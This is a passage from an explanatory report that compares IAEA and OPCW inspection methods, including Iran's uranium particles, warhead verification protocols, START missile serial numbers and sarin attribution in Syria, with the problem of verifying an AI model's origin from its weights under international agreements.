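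AI inspectors could adopt the anonymous samples and hidden controls with little change. But a model leaves no physical residue in the building where it ran. The IAEA can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium after a thorough cleaning, whereas an operator can completely remove a model file by deleting it and overwriting the disk. Inherited weights are harder to remove from a model that still has to work, but inspectors need access to the model to look for them.

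### Uranium particles in Iran

In February 2003, Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz. It said the programme was its own work, based on published information, and that it had not used nuclear material to test its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

The IAEA took swipe samples at the smaller plant before any uranium went in, to establish a baseline. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the IAEA's report to its board that August, records that the first results, which Iran received on 11 June, showed particles of highly enriched uranium, a material Iran had not declared. In August, Iranian officials said the particles must have come in on imported centrifuge components. They also admitted that Iran had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary in about 1987, so the programme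 had not been purely domestic.

The IAEA wanted to take swipe samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused in March 2003, moved equipment out and renovated part of the site. When inspectors took samples there in August, they still found particles of low and highly enriched uranium, the IAEA reported in November. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas.

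That admission did not explain the highly enriched particles, because Iran said it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2 percent. Iran gave the IAEA a list of components and identified the batches it blamed for the contamination. By November 2004, the agency had taken about 300 samples. The left-hand column below lists findings the IAEA (2004) reported, and the right-hand column gives a reasonable reading of each.

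| Finding | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Imported components carried low and highly enriched uranium, while domestic ones carried mostly low enriched uranium | The highly enriched particles arrived with the imports |
| Equipment at the Natanz pilot plant contained 54 percent particles before the plant began operating | The plant had not produced them |
| Samples from imported components and the workshop reached about 70 percent, with almost no depleted uranium | The enrichment took place elsewhere, because enrichment also produces depleted uranium |
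| Many particles contained extra uranium-236 | Somebody had enriched uranium recycled from a reactor |
| Particles of about 36 percent were concentrated mainly in one room of the workshop | There may have been another source |

Samples from a possible country of origin also contained extra uranium-236, but at a different level. Information from the main supplier state indicated that not all the highly enriched particles came from there. The IAEA therefore wanted to take its own samples of centrifuges in that country.

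The supplier was Pakistan, whose centrifuge technology had reached Iran through a black-market network. In 2005 the IAEA examined Pakistani components identical to those Iran had bought, and the results appeared to support Iran's account, according to Dawn's *Tests appear to back Iran on N traces*. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei, the agency's head, credited "the active cooperation of Pakistan" and said the results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium.

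The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) reported that swipes from a place in another country where the network had reportedly stored the components showed no nuclear material. The IAEA later suggested that this could be because the storage place had been renovated and the components had mostly stayed in their original packing. It also sampled a centrifuge that the network had supplied to another state, and the results again tended to support Iran's account. But in early 2007 the IAEA still described the source of the particles as unresolved.

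An AI inspector would depend on Alder's developer for reference weights, much as the IAEA depended on Pakistan for components. A mismatch between a trace and a declaration could also be useful before anyone explains it, as in Iran, where the particles led to a series of admissions.

Innocent contamination is a bigger problem for AI tests that compare phrasing than for tests that compare weights. A model can pick up another model's phrases from the public web, much as a clean component can pick up particles from equipment, but it cannot acquire billions of matching weights that way.

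### Attributes, templates and information barriers

A state that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to prove that the objects it dismantles are real warheads, without revealing how it builds them. Inspectors who compare secret model weights have much the same problem. Engineers have developed two ways to verify warheads under this constraint.

An attribute test checks for general properties. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such tests from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. A test might confirm that an object contains plutonium, that its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low enough for weapons, and that its plutonium mass is above an agreed minimum. The inspector needs no reference warhead, but a lump of weapons-grade plutonium could also pass the test.

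A template test compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead of the same type. It is harder to cheat, as long as the reference is genuine. The inspector could take the reference from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to put fake warheads on missiles it depends on.

Only the template approach suits a test of origin. Unrelated models can share an attribute, such as the number of weights or a benchmark score, so the inspector has to compare Heron with Alder itself. She could also borrow the random selection by taking the reference weights from servers already answering users, instead of accepting a file the developer has prepared.

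Both tests need an information barrier, because a detailed radiation measurement would reveal the warhead's design. The detector sends its measurements to a computer in a sealed box, which shows only a green or red light. The inspected state worries that the box might store or transmit secrets, and the inspector worries that it might always show green. To reassure both, the two sides can design the box together and build several copies. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others apart. She cannot examine the one used for the measurement, because it may still hold secret data.

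The same random selection would work for the computers in a neutral facility for AI models. But a leak there would be more serious, because a computer that compares weights has to hold all or most of a secret model, whereas an information barrier holds only a measurement of a warhead, which is not enough to build one.

### A comparison that reveals nothing

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret measurement. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors behind it. Denser parts block more neutrons, so the detector counts would normally form an image like an X-ray.

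The inspected state prevents this by secretly loading each detector with counts beforehand. It chooses them so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. Here is an invented example with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000:

| Detector | Counts loaded beforehand | Neutrons through a genuine warhead | Total | Neutrons through a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
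| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

All three detectors read 1,000 when the warhead is genuine, which tells the inspector nothing about its shape, but a fake produces a different reading on the first detector, so the inspector knows something is wrong.

A dishonest state could instead load the detectors to suit the fake, with 400, 500 and 200. To guard against this, the protocol requires a separately loaded set of detectors for each object, including the trusted reference, and the inspector randomly assigns the sets to the objects. If the set meant for the fake ends up behind the reference, the first detector reads 700. With one fake and one reference, the state has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in each round and a 3 percent chance over five rounds.

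The random variation in neutron counts could also give something away. If a detector receives n neutrons on average, the count varies from run to run with a variance of n. If the loaded counts were fixed, an inspector could repeat the measurement, calculate the variance and work out n. The state therefore draws each loaded count from a Poisson distribution, the distribution that neutron counts follow, with a mean of N − n, where N is the agreed total. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the final count has a mean and a variance of

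(N − n) + n = N,

whatever n was. With N at 1,000, honest readings vary by about 32, so a reading of 1,300 would be far outside the normal range.

One design for inspecting warheads uses detectors in which neutrons turn tiny droplets into visible bubbles, so the detectors don't need electronics that could hide a transmitter. Researchers at Princeton demonstrated the method in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes, but inspectors have not used it on warheads under any treaty.

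Parts of this protocol would be useful for models, especially the random assignment, which makes cheating risky without revealing secrets. But the protocol checks whether two objects are the same, so a fine-tuned copy of Alder would fail a direct equivalent for models. Weights also cannot be compared without electronics, and cryptographic proofs are the closest digital substitute for a non-electronic comparison.

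### Serial numbers on missiles

The START treaties used a simpler method, identifying weapons by serial number. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, required a unique number on every mobile intercontinental missile. New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, extended the requirement to all intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles and to heavy bombers.

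Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other where their numbered missiles were and when they moved. An inspector at a base could compare the numbers she saw with the database of these declarations. A missile with no entry, or one that should have been at another base, was evidence of a violation even if she did not know how many missiles the other side had hidden. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

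Because a painted number is easy to forge, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a tag made of reflective flakes set at random in clear resin. Even the tag's manufacturer cannot reproduce the arrangement of flakes. An inspector photographs the tag under lights from several angles and later checks that the pattern is the same.

The database is the most useful part of this precedent for AI. If every large model in service had to be registered, an unregistered model would be a violation whatever its origin. Harack and colleagues include a model registry among their additional verification mechanisms. The serial number does not transfer as well. A missile's number identifies one missile, but a fingerprint inserted into a model is copied along with the weights, so every later copy carries the same one. The fingerprint can help show which model a system came from, but not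 how many copies exist.

### From a chemical sample to a finding

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Its inspectors look for the chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules, including nerve agents and the substances used to make them.

Inspectors at a factory might take 250 grams of soil, 250 millilitres of water or a single wipe from a surface. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, they split the sample into eight portions. The inspected state gets one to check the results itself. The inspectors use two on site and set aside five for possible analysis elsewhere. They seal the containers and record everyone who handles them. UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, which covers UN investigations of alleged attacks, likewise requires documentation and secure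 storage until the sample is destroyed.

On site, a chemist uses an instrument that separates the compounds in the sample and breaks each one into fragments. Software then compares the pattern of fragment masses with the OPCW's reference database, which held about 5,200 such patterns by 2014 (Blum and Mamidanna, 2014, *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Outside experts check each proposed entry and a council of member states approves it, so the states have accepted the reference data before any dispute begins.

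If a case needs more analysis, the OPCW sends portions to at least two designated laboratories in different countries. A 2026 presentation by Atas shows that the OPCW's own laboratory first gives the samples new codes and adds control and blank samples. The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories worked on a case.

A laboratory must pass tests to gain and keep this role. Blum and Mamidanna, who worked at the OPCW's laboratory, describe the rules in 2014, when there were 21 designated laboratories. At least once a year, each had to identify chemicals in test samples, including some that were in no database. It earned an A for finding them all without a reporting error and a B for one miss or error. Over its last three tests, it needed at least two As and a B. A laboratory that reported a chemical that was not there failed immediately and lost its designation. Laboratories still have to pass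 regular tests to keep their status, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

AI inspectors could copy this system with few changes. An organiser could send laboratories pairs of models, some related and others similar but unrelated, and exclude any laboratory that reported a false match. Such a test would have exposed the flaw in the comparison that wrongly suggested Solar Open came from GLM.

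Using two laboratories to check a model would help less than it does in chemistry. If each chemistry laboratory has an independent 1 percent chance of contaminating a sample, both will do so only once in 10,000 cases. But two laboratories that run the same flawed comparison on the same weights will make the same mistake. They would need different methods, such as a weight comparison and a test for the training order, and these would have to fail for different reasons.

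### Managed access and challenge inspections

Because chemical companies worry about trade secrets and governments about military ones, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows managed access, which lets an inspected state protect some things as long as it gives inspectors another way to resolve their concern. The state may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of visiting them all.

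A state can also restrict what the instruments reveal. In restricted mode, the software searches only for chemicals relevant to the convention and hides everything else in the sample. This works like an information barrier, but the OPCW acknowledges that analysts may be unable to fully characterise the sample. They could also miss a banned chemical that is not in the database.

When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for analysis. A government that will not send chemical samples abroad is unlikely to send the weights of its best model, so inspectors may have to bring their equipment to the model.

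The Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state, with 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The inspected state cannot refuse, although the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote. The OPCW trains regularly for these inspections but had never carried one out by 2014, and no member appears to have requested one since. States may hold back because they fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

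A right to demand an inspection of any AI developer could fall out of use in the same way. Routine checks avoid this problem because nobody has to make an accusation first. The restricted instruments are a better precedent for routine comparisons of weights, but the OPCW's experience with sarin shows that proving origin can require the details those instruments hide.

### Tracing sarin to Syria's stockpile

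The nerve agent sarin breaks down quickly, but its breakdown products last longer. A paper for the OPCW's scientific advisory board compares the chemist's task to reconstructing a vase from its fragments. After an attack in Syria in August 2013, two designated laboratories examined tissue from a woman who had died, and both established that sarin had poisoned her, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Chemical Warfare Agents* (2026). This did not identify who made the sarin.

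To find the source of the sarin, chemists looked at impurities. Syria made sarin by mixing a chemical called DF with isopropanol, a common alcohol, and added hexamine to absorb the corrosive acid that the reaction produces. The hexamine and the impurities in the DF left traces in the final product.

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile the next year, which allowed the OPCW to take samples of its DF. Chemists could compare these traces with those samples. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN-OPCW investigation had laboratories compare samples from the attack with the stockpile. It concluded that October that the sarin had most likely been made with DF from Syria's original stockpile. One impurity, hexafluorophosphate, indicated that the producer had used hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that takes skill and proper equipment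 to handle. In January 2018, Reuters reported that laboratories had found matching markers in samples from two attacks in 2013, at Ghouta and Khan al-Assal.

The Syrian government of the time denied responsibility, and Russia supported it. Both pointed out that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and that other people had collected many of the samples. The investigators therefore could not vouch for the whole chain of custody, which was a serious weakness. But the Syrian government had also supplied samples from the site, and laboratories found sarin and hexamine in those too. Investigators had also attended autopsies of victims in Turkey.

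Another objection was that hexamine is easy to buy, since manufacturers use it in explosives and camping fuel. Hexamine alone would be poor evidence of origin, but the investigators relied on a combination of markers, including impurities from making the DF.

Russia also suggested that someone else could have made sarin using the Syrian recipe to incriminate the government. In 2013 it had blamed the sarin at Khan al-Assal on rebels with improvised equipment. The traces of hydrogen fluoride make improvised production unlikely, but they don't rule out a capable producer that knew the recipe. Even a perfect match with the stockpile would not show who released the sarin, because someone could have stolen the DF. Investigators blamed the Syrian government only after considering other evidence, including the crater and the movements of aircraft.

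The dispute continued despite the evidence. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation in November 2017. The following year, OPCW members voted to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In 2020 its new team attributed two more sarin attacks to the Syrian air force, again partly because of the chemical profile.

The impurities in sarin resemble the arbitrary features that a derived model inherits, such as the order of its hidden units. Weights are better evidence in this respect, because two models trained separately by the same recipe will have their hidden units in unrelated orders, while two batches of sarin made by the same recipe may have similar impurities even if they share no ingredients. But nobody could change the sarin after the attack, while Heron's developer can keep altering the model's weights until the day of the inspection.

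The sarin comparison would also have been impossible in restricted mode, because hexamine and hexafluorophosphate are not on the convention's lists. The OPCW allows a broader analysis when it investigates an alleged attack. Negotiators of an AI agreement could similarly limit routine inspections to a yes-or-no answer and allow more detailed results when there is good evidence of a violation.

### Physical samples and exact copies

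These methods depend on conditions that nuclear and chemical inspectors took decades to establish. Inspectors of AI models have only some of them.

| Condition | Nuclear and chemical inspections | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting traces | Particles and breakdown products often survive cleaning | A deleted file can disappear completely |
| Reference samples | Declared stocks, or samples from a cooperating state | Available for open-weight models, otherwise only from the developer |
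| Qualified laboratories | International networks with regular quality checks | No international network for tests of origin |
| Rules of evidence | Agreed procedures for sampling, custody and analysis | No agreed test, threshold or set of controls |
| Cost of another copy | Raw material and a plant to process it | The cost of storing the file |

Nuclear inspectors can discover a theft of plutonium by measuring the stock and comparing it with the records, because the stolen material is no longer there. When somebody copies an AI model's weights, the developer still has the originals, so an inventory of models would look the same before and after the theft.

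A thief can also alter a copied model far more easily than a state can alter uranium. Changing the share of uranium-235 in a batch requires specialised equipment, such as centrifuges, or different uranium to blend in, whereas a short program can reorder a model's hidden units.

Yet exact copying also helps the inspector. Testing can use up a physical sample, and the OPCW's advisers warn that faint traces can stick to a container's walls during long storage, so later analysis finds nothing. A file doesn't wear out, and any number of laboratories can test identical copies. If inspectors have the weight files of both models, the comparison can also be much more conclusive than the one between Iranian and Pakistani centrifuge parts. The IAEA could not explain every uranium particle after more than three years, while the best weight tests can rule out a coincidental match within hours.

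### Does the IAEA offer a useful model for AI?

The most detailed comparison so far comes from Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. She lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looks for an AI counterpart to each. She rates their feasibility on technical, institutional and political grounds, and by how soon anyone could introduce them. Her paper discusses three in detail:

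| IAEA tool | Proposed AI version | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, scientific papers and other public information | A public database of model releases, patents, company statements and shipments of hardware | High, because it needs nobody's permission |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's legal duties | Voluntary reports by developers on incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium, because companies have to agree |
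| A list of all nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, because it needs an international body with the power to demand it |

None of these would test a model's weights. The proposed inventory covers chips and other equipment, which inspectors can count, so it avoids the problem that someone can steal a model by copying it and leave the original in place. Krawec's broader recommendation applies more directly to questions of origin. She attributes much of the IAEA's success to checking a state's declarations against inspections and public information, so that an error or lie in one may show up in another. Inspectors used this approach in the Iranian case, drawing on swipe samples, interviews, shipping documents and help from other governments.

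Researchers disagree about how far the comparison with AI goes. Krawec notes that critics have often dismissed an "IAEA for AI" because the technologies differ, the rules would be hard to enforce, and states play a different role. She takes no position on whether such an agency should exist, but argues that individual IAEA tools may be useful even if the institution as a whole is a poor model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying AI agreements could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

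Much of the disagreement depends on what inspectors would be checking. Baker focuses on AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, with precedents in other fields, for detecting secret data centres and forbidden training runs. Harack and colleagues also focus on chips, because a physical asset is easier to control than data or algorithms. The nuclear analogy is strongest for agreements that cover chips, since chips, like centrifuges, come from factories, take up space and use electricity.

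The analogy with nuclear and chemical inspection is weaker for an agreement that depends on a model's origin, because inspectors would have to trace a file. The most relevant methods in these proposals are the least technical. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors interview a developer's staff and audit its training records, the kind of evidence that settled the Solar Open dispute. Krawec's public database might have picked up the leaked model name that connected Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5, and an inspector would then have known which two models to compare.
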